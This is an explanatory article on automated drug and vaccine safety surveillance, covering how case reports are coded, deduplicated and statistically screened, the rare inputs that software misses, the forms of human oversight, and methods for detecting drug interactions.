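# Human review of rare failures in automated safety surveillance

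## How automated safety surveillance works and where people take part

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines and vaccines. Safety problems often emerge only after a product goes on sale, so companies and regulators keep collecting case reports for as long as patients use it. A case report, also called an individual case safety report (ICSR), records a suspected harm in one patient. That harm is called an adverse event, which means any harmful occurrence in a patient given a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.

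There are too many safety reports for staff to read them all with equal care, so software sorts, codes and screens them. The software handles common reports well but can fail on uncommon ones, so organisations assign people to look for what it missed. The main subject here is drugs and vaccines, but some evidence comes from medical-device reporting and cancer screening where drug safety lacks it.

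### Who collects the reports

In the European Union the reports go to EudraVigilance, a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs on behalf of the EU's medicines regulators. The EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 31.2 million reports in the database, covering nearly 17.9 million cases. There are more reports than cases because a case often has follow-up reports. In 2025 the database received 1,765,581 reports on authorised products, 0.5% more than in 2024.

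The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long kept separate databases for drugs (FAERS), vaccines (VAERS) and other products. On 11 March 2026 it replaced them with a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Medical devices, human food and tobacco were due to be added in May, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. The vendor IntuitionLabs says the old databases received roughly 6 million reports a year, including those on devices and animal drugs. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, FDA scientists Ball and Dal Pan (2022) counted, for drugs alone, nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand more directly from the public.

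The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation established in 1978, operates the drug-monitoring programme of the World Health Organization (WHO) under an agreement between the WHO and the Swedish government. It also maintains VigiBase, the WHO's global database. According to the centre's page *The global medicines safety database*, VigiBase held more than 40 million reports from over 180 programme members in February 2025.

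The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), in Geneva, brings regulators, companies and academics together in working groups. It does not collect reports or make law, but the groups' guidance has shaped how countries report adverse reactions to one another since the 1980s. Its fourteenth group began work in early 2022 and published its conclusions in December 2025 as *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*. The report sets out principles for using such software, names systems already in routine use, and defines the forms of human oversight.

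### One case report, from receipt to action

In an invented case, a woman of 58 starts a new tablet for high blood pressure. Three weeks later she feels sick, turns yellow and goes into hospital with a failing liver. Her daughter e-mails the manufacturer, and the hospital pharmacist, who doesn't know about the e-mail, files a report with the national regulator.

At intake, staff or software must turn the e-mail into a record. Several large organisations automate the repetitive part with robotic process automation, in which scripts follow fixed rules and operate the screens of other programs as a clerk would. Translation software may also be used at this stage, and the FDA lists AI-based redaction and digitization tools among the features of AEMS. Cases also come from medical journals. According to CIOMS, EudraVigilance and Lareb, the Dutch monitoring centre, both routinely use AI for literature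 surveillance.

The next step is the validity check. Ball and Dal Pan list four elements that a valid report must have: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product. The daughter's e-mail has all four. A fixed rule can check whether four fields are filled in, but finding the elements in a rambling message takes a language-processing program or a person. If details are missing, staff write back to ask for them. Drafting these follow-up letters is one of the early uses of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

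Staff or software then extract the details from the free text and put them into structured fields for the tablet, the dates, the patient's age and the jaundice. By 2022, the FDA was using a tool that extracts ages from narratives. Each event then receives a code from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that "turned yellow" in one report and "icteric" in another are both coded as jaundice. Medicines get codes from a separate dictionary, and for VigiBase a trained program, WHODrug Koda, assigns them automatically. A wrong code affects every later step, because those steps count codes. If the only event coded from the e-mail is nausea, the liver failure does not appear in the statistics, although anyone who reads the narrative can still find it.

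The record also needs to show whether the event was serious. "Serious" is a regulatory term for events that are fatal, life-threatening or disabling, that cause or prolong a hospital stay, that involve a birth defect, or that are otherwise medically important. This patient's hospital admission makes the event serious, and the law gives the company less time to pass on a serious report than a non-serious one. Companies have built classifiers to make this distinction, using programs that learn categories from examples people have already labelled. Most reports are classed as serious. The European Medicines Agency counted 435,085 non-serious reports in 2025, about a quarter of those it received.

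Two records of the same woman are now on their way to the same database, and the duplicate check should link them. The Uppsala centre's program, vigiMatch, compares patient details, drugs and event descriptions and flags pairs that look too alike (Algarvio, Conceição and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance*). FAERS and EudraVigilance have used comparable methods. Simple matching rules are more common because they are easier to set up, but CIOMS finds that they perform worse. CIOMS also judges that a missed duplicate in a very large database does little or no harm to patient safety. A false match, which merges two patients into one, is more worrying when the harm is rare, because it could remove one of only three cases of liver failure.

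Statistical screening examines the whole database rather than single cases. Since the late 1990s, regulators and monitoring centres have relied on disproportionality, which compares the number of reports that mention both a medicine and an event with the number expected. EudraVigilance produced 14,555 such screening outputs in 2025, covering 2,799 substances. Screening at VigiBase and Lareb goes further by using predictive models. The VigiBase model, vigiRank, also takes into account the geographic spread of the reports and the quality of their content. Screening yields potential signals. A signal is information that suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that merits investigation.

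Medical assessment happens at two levels. A doctor or pharmacist may judge a single case, considering, for example, whether a tablet probably caused a woman's liver failure or whether she also had hepatitis. Later, assessors read the whole series of similar cases alongside trial data and the literature. According to Ball and Dal Pan, single-case assessment still relies mainly on expert judgement, with the expert weighing all the evidence together without a formula. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some companies routinely use software to triage incoming reports. The pharmacovigilance centre in Porto uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that experts drew up by hand. Algarvio and colleagues, some of whom work at the centre, report that the network cut the time for causality assessment from days to hours and that its results agreed closely with expert judgement.

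The last step is regulatory action, most often a change to the product label. In 2025 the EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by EMA staff and 27 by member states. Twenty-six led to new label text. The committee thought routine monitoring was enough for 12, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The remaining one, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review. The 26 label changes amount to one for about every 68,000 reports received that year. This ratio is crude, since assessors also use reports from earlier years and other sources, but it gives an idea of how sparse the important material is.

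Across the whole process, the software in routine use consists mostly of fixed rules, statistics and trained classifiers. CIOMS describes generative language models as early applications, and one of its worked examples is a model that extracts data for case processing. This account has a large gap because companies buy much of their software from vendors who publish nothing about it, so outsiders cannot tell how widely it runs or how often it errs. Algarvio and colleagues conclude that AI in the field remains mainly confined to academic research. That conclusion fits poorly with the big databases, where duplicate detection has run for years, but better with most published models.

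Evidence of benefit is even weaker. *Artificial intelligence and computational methods in the Asia-Pacific pharmacovigilance landscape* (Kusnadi, Wangge and Perdana, 2026) reviewed 64 studies from 14 countries. Several reported good results at extracting or classifying text, but the reviewers found little evidence that this led to better safety decisions. They rated 11 of the 14 studies that built or tested prediction models as having a high risk of bias, largely because nobody had tried the models on outside data.

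### Rare events, uncommon inputs and rare failures

Discussions of what software misses tend to confuse three things. The first is a rare event, meaning an uncommon harm. If a doctor reports acute liver failure on the standard electronic form and spells the drug's name correctly, the record is ordinary and the software codes it without error, even though the harm may affect only one user in 100,000.

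An uncommon input is an unusual report. For example, a patient might report nausea, one of the most common harms, in a photographed handwritten letter that mixes two languages and refers to the tablet by a nickname. The software may still extract the right drug and event.

A rare failure is an infrequent system error, and it can affect even a routine record. For example, software that has correctly coded ten thousand typed reports of headache after a flu vaccine might attach the wrong vaccine to the next one. Generative models are prone to this because their output can vary between runs on the same input.

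This distinction affects how reviewers search for failures. A reviewer who reads only reports of rare diseases will never see the headache case. Conversely, a program may fail on every handwritten letter it receives, but if letters make up one report in 5,000, the overall error rate will hardly change.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

Suppose a program screens 10,000 reports to find the 100 that a medical assessor would want to see. It selects 240 and sets aside the rest as not needing human review.

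| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Set aside | 20 | 9,740 | 9,760 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all reports that matter, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of the reports that matter which the program picks out, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of the picked-out reports that matter, 80 out of 240, or 33%. The program missed the 20 reports in the lower left cell. Someone looking for them would have to read an average of 488 set-aside reports to find each one.

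Accuracy isn't a useful measure here, because a program that set aside every report would be correct about 99% of the time, while the program in the table classifies 98.2% of reports correctly. Precision depends on prevalence. If only 10 reports in 10,000 mattered and the program behaved as before, recall would stay at 80% but precision would fall to about 5%.

Published evaluations often combine recall and precision into one number, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1, and the program above scores 0.47. Ball and Dal Pan collected scores from the literature that, for case processing, ranged from 0.36 for finding the sentence that describes the event to 0.91 for the reporter's occupation. Classifiers for seriousness scored 0.76 to 0.79, and the FDA's own program for spotting possible anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after H1N1 influenza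 vaccination scored 0.758.

Those figures predate the spread of large language models and are a poor guide to what a current system could do. The standard Ball and Dal Pan set is less dated. Where an error could hide an important signal, they want a score close to 1 before software runs without human review. They also want experts to find no obvious pattern in its mistakes, and the mistakes to resemble disagreements among experts. The requirement that there be no obvious pattern is the one that matters for uncommon reports, because a program can score very well overall and still fail on the same small class every time.

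### Three arrangements for human oversight

CIOMS takes its three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. In the invented case, a classifier proposes "serious" and a safety officer confirms or changes it before the record moves on. Human-on-the-loop means that the system has more autonomy, while people intervene in its design and monitor its operation. In duplicate detection, for example, the software might link the two records by itself, with somebody checking a batch of its links once a month. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system as a whole. They weigh its legal, ethical and social effects, decide whether, when and how to use it, and can override it.

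One product can involve all three. A company's management decides to build a coding tool (human-in-command), its safety staff help assemble the test data and later check the tool's quality (on the loop), and a coder finishes each record if the tool is only partly automatic (in the loop). CIOMS acknowledges that sources define these terms differently. Its summary describes human-on-the-loop as a human checking a machine's result, which could mean checking every result or only a sample. The difference is large for rare failures, because a person who checks every result will have each error on the screen, although among thousands of correct results, while a person who checks a sample will probably not be shown a rare error at all.

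CIOMS says that some human oversight is necessary as a rule, and that an organisation that leaves people out of a process altogether should justify this with a risk assessment. It accepts that people may check a high percentage of a new system's output at first, then less as results on pre-defined indicators build confidence. An error that occurs once in many thousands of reports barely affects such indicators, so checks can be reduced while it goes unnoticed. CIOMS also mentions the option of having the system flag difficult cases to a specialist. This helps with uncommon inputs if they lower the software's confidence, but it would not catch the headache report with the wrong vaccine if the software assigned the code with full confidence.

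## Identify the rare cases a system is likely to miss

Many reports cause errors without lowering the software's confidence, so reviewers have to know how to recognize them. Some inputs damage a single record as it enters the database, while others leave each record correct but distort the counts used in statistical screening.

### Seriousness implied but not stated

In the invented liver case, suppose the daughter had written, "They kept Mum in for nine days and told us to come and say goodbye." She doesn't use the words "hospital" or "life-threatening", and she leaves the seriousness box on the form empty. A fixed rule that checks the box would miss her report. A trained classifier may do better, but if doctors and company staff wrote most of its training examples, it will depend on their vocabulary.

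A person can notice when the consequences are out of proportion to the coded event. For example, nausea alone rarely keeps anyone away from home for nine days. Other signs that the event was more serious than its code include a relative writing about the patient in the past tense, a drug that doctors normally give only in intensive care, or a remark that the patient no longer drives.

Reports of the same case can differ in how they code seriousness. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, examined 2,297 reports to the FDA by hand and found 237 sets in which two or more reports described one case. In 94 of the 222 sets coded as serious, the reports differed on the kind of seriousness. For example, one report might list hospitalisation and another both hospitalisation and danger to life. A table in the paper gives 60% agreement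 on "serious versus non-serious", but that also leaves exactly 94 sets in disagreement, so the figure probably describes agreement on the kind of seriousness. The study did not separate coding by people from coding by software, and some differences may reflect later information about the patient.

### Unusual wording, other languages and negation

Given the report "No rash, no fever, but he went the colour of a banana," a program that searches for event terms will find rash and fever, which the writer denies, and miss the jaundice, which the writer describes without naming. Newer language models use the surrounding words and usually interpret a plain denial correctly. Sentences are harder when the negative word applies to something other than the event. "No improvement in the rash" confirms a rash, and "they couldn't rule out a stroke" leaves the question open, which is hard to record in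 a coded field.

Translation also creates errors. A Spanish patient who is "constipado" has a cold, but a literal translation gives "constipation". A French patient's "crise de foie" is usually indigestion, but translated literally it becomes a "liver crisis" and adds a false case to a count that assessors watch closely.

Long inputs are a further risk. *Black Swan Events and Intelligent Automation for Routine Safety Surveillance* (Kjoersvik and Bate, 2022) gives the example of audio recordings and chatbot transcripts, from which software must extract a few relevant facts and may leave out a critical one. A reviewer can check for this by matching each complaint in the narrative to a code. The warning signs are a vivid passage with no code and a code for something the writer denies.

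### Confused and invented drug names

A patient may misspell hydroxyzine, an antihistamine for itching, as something close to hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure. Software that picks the nearest dictionary entry will return a real drug, but it may be the wrong one. A brand name can also stand for different substances in different countries, and a newly launched drug may not be in the dictionary yet. Generative models compose text from likely sequences, so they can produce a convincing name for a drug that does not exist. A guardrail, meaning an automatic check on the model's output, can stop an invented name by looking it up, but it will not stop a real name used in the wrong place.

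The reason for treatment often exposes the error, as when a report lists hydralazine for itching, which it is not used to treat. A dose that matches no strength on sale is also suspicious, as is a name in the structured field that appears nowhere in the narrative. Disagreement over drugs is common. Janiczak and colleagues found that the suspect products matched in only 70% of their sets, and the other medicines the patient was taking matched in 62%.

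### Medication errors and unusual routes

Arthritis patients on methotrexate take the tablets once a week, and taking them every day can destroy the bone marrow. A record with "daily" in the frequency field looks ordinary because people take most tablets daily, but a pharmacist who reads it next to a falling white cell count will recognise the mistake. Software that looks for adverse events may also set aside reports of errors that caused no harm, although these reports could reveal a confusing label before someone is injured.

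Errors that look extreme run the opposite risk, since quality-control software may treat them as typing mistakes. Kjoersvik and Bate describe programs that highlight implausible data, such as an extreme dose combined with a particular dosage form, or propose a correction. If the patient really took that dose, accepting the correction removes a real finding from the record.

A system can also miss harm from a drug taken by an unusual route. An oral medicine can cause a reaction at the injection site if somebody crushes a tablet and injects it. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) uses this pair as an example of a drug and event that cannot occur together, and a validation rule based on the same assumption would reject a true report. A reviewer should look for phrases such as "by mistake" or "I thought it was",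 and ask whether the odd dose or route would explain the harm. If a report records a tenfold overdose and the patient collapsed an hour later, the dose is probably not a typing error.

### Pregnancy, children and rare diseases

A pregnancy report concerns two patients, but the usual record is designed for one. For example, if a 31-year-old mother took an antidepressant and her baby has a heart defect, software that combines their details may record the heart defect as the mother's or list the baby as taking the antidepressant. The word "weeks" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the length of the pregnancy, the baby's age or the duration of treatment.

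The unit of age matters for children because a 3 in the age field could mean days, months or years. An impossible combination of age, dose and event is the clearest sign of a mix-up, and the narrative often resolves it. Janiczak's team found the patient's age or sex in the narratives of 120 reports whose structured fields lacked it. Small children also cannot describe their symptoms, so a parent may write that the boy "stopped playing" or "won't put his foot down", phrases that don't resemble medical terms.

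A model has few examples of rare diseases to learn from, and it may mistake a symptom of the disease for an effect of the drug, or the reverse. Kjoersvik and Bate warn that privacy software may remove medically important details along with personal ones. Many rare diseases are named after people, such as Fabry disease and Wilson disease, and a program that deletes names could delete the diagnosis. A gap in a sentence about the patient's medical history is worth checking against the original.

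### Too few reports for statistics

A correctly coded report can still go unnoticed because there are too few others like it. Disproportionality analysis compares the observed count of reports, O, with the expected count, E, for each pair of drug and event. The databases don't count people who took the drug without trouble, so analysts estimate E from the reports themselves. They multiply the number of reports that mention the drug by the number that mention the event, then divide by the total number of reports, as Huang and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*. If 1,000 reports mention the drug and 2,000 mention the event in a database of 20 million, E is 0.1.

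The measure that the Uppsala centre developed is the information component, or IC:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the pair turns up as often as expected, and each further point means a doubling. The added halves pull the result towards 0. They hardly matter when the counts are large and matter a great deal when they are small. Analysts then calculate a lower limit, below which the true value has only a 2.5% chance of lying, and flag the pair if that limit is above 0. A common approximation is:

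Lower limit ≈ IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

With E at 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Reports (O) | O divided by E | IC | Lower limit | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | −2.5 | No |
| 2 | 20 | 2.1 | −0.5 | No |
| 3 | 30 | 2.5 | +0.5 | Yes |

The approximation is close even at these small numbers. The documentation of the R statistical function *ci_for_ic* describes the direct method, which adds the halves and takes the limit from a gamma distribution, a probability curve for the true ratio. The direct method gives −0.53 for two reports and +0.49 for three, while the formula gives −0.53 and +0.47.

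When a pair's expected count is low, the raw ratio of observed to expected reports swings widely by chance, as Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011) explain in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*. It can therefore be reasonable to ignore a pair that people report 20 times as often as expected. Suppose 100,000 pairs have no causal link and an expected count of 0.1 each. If the reports arrive independently, about 470 of these pairs will collect two or more reports by chance, and about 15 will collect three or more. A large database contains far more than 100,000 pairs, and assessors who had to investigate every coincidence would have little time left for real harms.

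Because of this caution, two reports can never raise a flag, since their lower limit only reaches about −0.3 even when E is almost zero. Three reports are enough if E is below about a third, but five are needed when E is 1. Drug interactions are even harder to flag, because both drugs and the event have to appear in the same report.

Statisticians have tried to recover some of the lost sensitivity by borrowing information from similar drugs. Huang and Chakraborty point to cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug that left the US market within four years of its launch because it caused fatal muscle breakdown. Doctors detected this harm early partly because they already knew of it from two older drugs of the same class. In Huang and Chakraborty's simulations, their model often found at least twice as many true signals as existing methods when the signals were weak and the events rare. However,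 simulated data follow rules that the researchers choose, and there is no information from similar drugs to borrow when a harm is wholly new.

Someone who reads the two reports has information that the formula lacks. The harm may have returned when the patient took the drug again, or a biopsy may have excluded other causes. The event may be one that almost never happens without a drug. Tan and colleagues also argue against reducing the statistics to signal or no signal, because an estimate of 1.5 with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 should be treated differently from the same estimate with an interval from 1.45 to 1.65. A reviewer who sees only the list of flags cannot distinguish these two results.

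### A new syndrome with no dictionary term

The count also depends on everyone using the same term. Practolol, a heart drug of the 1970s, caused a syndrome that affected the eyes and skin and, in some patients, thickened the lining of the abdomen. Nobody had described the syndrome before, and according to Kjoersvik and Bate the reports were non-specific.

Suppose six patients have such a syndrome and coders record only the main complaint of each. They code two cases as dry eye, two as rash and two as peritonitis. If E is 0.1 for each term, each pair of reports has a lower limit of −0.5, so the system flags none of them. Dry eye and rash are common complaints, so their real expected counts would be higher and their lower limits even lower. If the coders had put all six reports under a single term with the same E, the lower limit would be about +2.

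Software cannot choose a term that the dictionary lacks, and a program that always picks the closest one gives no sign that the fit is poor. Reviewers also lacked a term when clots together with low platelet counts followed some COVID-19 vaccines. A detailed, alarming story under a vague code such as "feeling abnormal" should alert a person, as should a doctor's comment that she has never seen anything like it. So should the same odd combination of affected organs in several patients, which is visible only to someone who reads the cases side by side.

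### Duplicates that hide or create a pattern

When the threshold is three reports, a single extra or missing record can decide whether a flag appears. If two patients are harmed and two people report the same patient's case, the count reaches three and raises a flag that the evidence does not justify. If three patients are harmed, wrongly merging any of their records removes a justified flag. Duplicates of other reports can also hide a signal by inflating the background counts that analysts use to calculate E.

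Janiczak and colleagues examined 2,297 reports and found that 901 (39%) were duplicates. The largest set contained 21 reports of one case. The reports came from 12 FDA safety reviews that the researchers had selected, so the 39% is not an estimate for the whole database. A review of an eye problem contained no duplicates, but in a review of heart problems with anti-infective drugs, 51 of the 54 reports were duplicates, so those 54 reports might describe only a few patients.

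Exact matching would miss most of the duplicates. Only 39 of the 237 sets, or 16%, agreed on all seven items compared: age, sex, country, suspect products, other medicines, outcome and event codes. Event codes agreed least often, in 29% of sets. The narratives were much more alike, with a median similarity of 0.87 for pairs of duplicates, where 1 means identical, against 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. But reports in the same safety review describe the same drug and harm, so even non-duplicates resemble each other. Within a review, the median for non-duplicates rose to 0.67, and a cut-off that caught 92% of duplicates also caught 30% of non-duplicate pairs. Text comparison is therefore weakest within a case series, where wrongly merging two reports does the most damage.

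The Uppsala centre has rebuilt vigiMatch, its duplicate-detection program, to deal with a related weakness. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older version used worldwide reporting patterns to measure how surprising a match was. This produced many false matches in countries whose drugs or events differ from the world average, especially during mass campaigns. If a school vaccinates all its twelve-year-old girls on one morning and ten of them faint, the reports describe ten different girls but share the same age, sex, date, vaccine and event.

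The new version uses reporting rates for each country, extracts dates from the free text and has separate models for drugs and vaccines. Its precision was 92% for vaccines and 54% for drugs, against 41% for the older method. Recall across the test sets ranged from 80% to 85% for vaccines and from 40% to 86% for drugs, against 24% to 53% for the older method. The improvement is large, but 46 of every 100 drug pairs that the new version flags are still false matches, which is a strong reason for a person to check them before anyone merges them. The vaccine results exclude reports on COVID-19 vaccines, which were used in the largest vaccination campaign.

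Two features of the program matter for rare harms. It gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than on a common one such as paracetamol. This is sensible for most pairs, but it also raises the score when two different patients took the same rare drug. A separate rule rejects pairs whose age, sex and dates conflict overall, but it can keep these patients' reports apart only if they contain such details. The program also compares two reports only if they share at least one drug and one broad class of event, so it may never compare a record that has the wrong drug name with its duplicate.

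A reviewer can look for details that reports about different patients would be unlikely to share, such as an unusual laboratory value, an identical phrase or a citation of the same journal article. In the FDA study, published cases made up 34% of the duplicates and 11% of the other reports. Different hospitals or incompatible test results suggest that the reports describe two patients. Reviewers also need a manageable list of possible duplicates. Barrett and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation in which assessors at national authorities were overwhelmed by false matches and misclassified some real duplicates.

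### Inputs that changed after the model was built

A model is trained on reports from one period, and later reports differ. For example, narratives may shrink to one line after a regulator launches a phone app, or younger people may start taking a diabetes drug for weight loss. Sometimes a field disappears, as with patients' initials, which the older vigiMatch compared but VigiBase no longer provides. Such changes are commonly called data drift, and Kjoersvik and Bate note that it can be almost imperceptible as it happens.

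One recommendation is that organisations set a performance threshold in advance and send work to human reviewers when the model crosses it. Others are to monitor how much data is missing and to retrain the model after a set time, even if nothing has triggered retraining. An overall threshold will be crossed when a new app affects half of all reports, but probably not when one small hospital changes its form.

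Reviewers may notice small changes first, such as making the same correction several times in a week or finding a familiar field suddenly empty. They should find the cause before anyone retrains the model, because a shift in the reports can be the first sign of a new harm. Kjoersvik and Bate draw this lesson from practolol.

### Events that nobody foresaw

These cases all reflect a more general worry that automation will fail on the one extreme event that matters most. Kjoersvik and Bate discuss this worry using "black swan", Nassim Taleb's term for events that are unpredictable, have severe consequences and seem obvious afterwards. They apply the term to unexpected signals that changed the balance of benefit and risk for a medicine. A model that learns from common reports might filter out the first sign of such an event as noise.

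They argue that well-designed systems can cope with the danger they raise. Their main step is to distinguish events that surprise doctors by contradicting medical knowledge from events whose data are unfamiliar to the software. Many medical surprises arrive in ordinary records, with well-known terms in the usual fields, and software should process these without difficulty. For unfamiliar data, they propose that the model report its confidence, decline to answer when it has no basis for an answer, and run alongside a second method that works differently. They add that manual processing has never guaranteed detection either. Their argument covers the intake and processing of reports, but not the later statistical search.

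They classify four historical examples in this way.

| Event | Were the data unusual? | Did it surprise doctors? |
|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, and a bowel that folds into itself | Only in the number of reports | No |
| Cisapride, a stomach drug, and a disturbed heart rhythm | Only in the number of reports | Yes |
| Practolol and its new syndrome | Yes | Yes |
| Silicone breast implants and disorders resembling autoimmune disease | Reports were late or missing | Yes |

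A human reader could have recognised the RotaShield cases, since the diagnosis was familiar and a link was plausible. Kjoersvik and Bate expect software to recognise such cases too, provided that the reports accumulate as they did in earlier safety problems. This may be too hopeful, because the patients were infants of similar age with the same vaccine and the same bowel problem, and the older vigiMatch wrongly flagged similar reports from vaccination campaigns as duplicates. Kjoersvik and Bate also warn that a duplicate check could wrongly treat a sudden group of similar new cases as copies of one case. A person reading the narratives would have had a good chance of telling the infants apart.

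A reader of the cisapride reports could have recognised the heart problem but might well have dismissed the drug as its cause, because the link seemed medically implausible at the time and some experts disputed it. Software that codes each event and adds it to a count has an advantage here because expert opinion doesn't affect the count. Practolol is the strongest example in favour of human reading, though one report would probably not have been enough. A reader needed to see several patients' stories together and keep an open mind about symptoms that seemed to belong to different specialties.

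The database did not contain the reports of the breast implant problem, so nobody could have found it by reading the database more carefully. Kjoersvik and Bate accept that no model can make up for missing data and call for surveillance of other data sources that does not depend on somebody first suspecting a link.

These verdicts rest on hindsight, which is part of Taleb's definition and makes it easy to overrate what a reader would have noticed at the time. The case for the software is also untested, because Kjoersvik and Bate ran no model on the four examples. They worked for the drug companies MSD and GSK and had support from an industry group. A stronger test would run the original reports through a current system in the order they arrived, and record which report first prompted an alert from the software and, separately, from a human reader.

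## Look for unusual drug interactions

A drug interaction occurs when two drugs taken together have an effect that would not be expected from their separate effects. Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007), in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*, cite an estimate that interactions cause between 6% and 30% of adverse drug reactions. Interactions are harder to find than the harms of single drugs because, as Tan and colleagues explain, standard screening examines one drug and one event at a time. If two drugs damage the liver only in combination and few patients take both, the damage adds a handful of liver reports to the thousands that each drug already has, too few to make either drug's count stand out.

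### Many pairs, few reports

Screening pairs directly is also difficult, because most combinations of two drugs and an event have no reports. The 2,799 substances that EudraVigilance screening covered in 2025 form 3.9 million pairs. With only 1,000 event terms, that makes 3.9 billion combinations, about 125 for every report in the database. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* used the WHO's global database because too few patients take gemcitabine, a cancer drug, with an oral anticoagulant for one country's reports to be enough. Analysts often exclude pairs with very few cases from the start. *Detection of Clinically Significant Drug-Drug Interactions in Fatal Torsades de Pointes*, which searched FDA reports for pairs linked to a dangerous heart rhythm, considered only pairs with at least three cases.

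Reports on patients who take many drugs make interactions harder to identify. Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023), in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, found that 43% of 9.2 million FDA reports named more than one drug. A report that names ten drugs contains 45 pairs, and at most a few of them can have caused the harm. Drugs that doctors usually prescribe together, such as certain antibiotics, repeatedly appear with the same events and can look as if they interact.

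Other reports list too few drugs. The reporter can label each drug as suspected, interacting or merely taken at the same time, but often suspects one drug and treats the other as incidental or leaves it out. A search limited to drugs labelled as interacting would miss many cases, so Norén and colleagues count every report that names both drugs, whatever the labels. If the second drug is missing from the structured fields, this count misses the report, but a reviewer may still find the drug in the narrative, for example in a remark that the patient "had just finished something for her chest".

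### Two mechanisms

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the level of another in the body, often by acting on an enzyme that breaks the other drug down. If the first drug blocks the enzyme, an ordinary dose of the second builds up to an overdose, and the report describes a familiar side effect that is unusually severe for the dose. If the first drug makes the body produce more of the enzyme, the level of the second falls and the treatment may fail. Rifampicin, an antibiotic for tuberculosis, lowers the levels of the hormones in contraceptive pills this way. The harm may then be reported as an unplanned pregnancy, which a reader could easily mistake for an ordinary failure of the pill.

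In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same function of the body, and blood levels of both can stay normal. Aspirin and ticlopidine both stop platelets from clumping, so doctors sometimes prescribe them together, but the combination can cause bleeding. Two drugs can also work against each other by competing for the same receptor. Normal blood levels therefore make a pharmacokinetic interaction less likely but don't rule out a pharmacodynamic one.

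### The Omega measure

Norén and colleagues developed a measure called Omega (Ω) for screening drug pairs in the WHO's database. It works like the information component, except that the observed count, O, is the number of reports that contain both drugs and the event. The difficult part is working out how many such reports there would be if the drugs did not interact.

The calculation starts with the share of reports that contain the event in three groups: those naming neither drug, those naming only drug A and those naming only drug B. Each share, f, is converted to odds, f / (1 − f), and combined as follows:

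Expected odds with both drugs = odds with A only + odds with B only − odds with neither

The subtraction is needed because the background risk is part of both single-drug figures and would otherwise count twice. If the event is less common with one drug than with neither, the formula uses the background odds for that drug, so that an apparent protective effect does not lower the expectation. Dividing the expected odds by one plus the expected odds gives a rate, and multiplying that rate by the number of reports that name both drugs gives the expected count, E. Then:

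Ω = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

Suppose the event appears in 0.1% of reports with neither drug, 1% with only drug A and 0.2% with only drug B. At such low rates, the odds almost equal the rates, so the expected rate with both drugs is about 1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1%. If 40 reports name both drugs, the expected number that include the event, E, is 40 × 0.011 = 0.44. As with the information component, a lower limit above 0 flags the drug pair.

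| Cases observed (O) | O divided by E | Ω | Lower limit | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | −1.2 | No |
| 3 | 6.8 | 1.9 | −0.2 | No |
| 4 | 9.1 | 2.3 | +0.5 | Yes |

Three cases are nearly seven times the expected number but still raise no flag. A real interaction could easily stay below the threshold. If the true rate with both drugs were 5%, more than four times the expected rate, 40 reports would contain two cases on average, and the chance of four or more would be about 14%.

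An omitted drug weakens the result in two ways. If two of the four reporters leave out drug B, the observed count drops to two. Their reports also move to the group with drug A only, which raises the rate used to calculate E. If that group started with 1,000 reports, E rises from 0.44 to 0.49 and the lower limit falls from +0.5 to about −1.3.

Omega adds the separate risks of the two drugs, whereas most earlier methods in effect multiplied them, and this choice can reverse the result. Cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug withdrawn after fatal cases of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown), was often reported together with gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. In WHO data up to the end of 2004, rhabdomyolysis appeared in 0.1% of reports with neither drug, 4% with only gemfibrozil, 25% with only cerivastatin and 76% with both (1,084 of 1,431 reports). Adding the risks gives an expected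 rate of 27% for the combination, so the observed rate was nearly three times higher than expected. Multiplying them gives about 94%, because each drug alone raises the odds many times over, and the observed 76% then looks like a protective effect. Logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies risks, did give this pair a negative interaction.

The additive method has its own drawback, which is that Omega stays near zero when two drugs simply add their risks. Norén and colleagues intended this, since they were looking for effects beyond independent action. But a frail patient on two sedatives may still be in more danger than on either one alone, so the lack of a flag is not evidence that the combination is safe.

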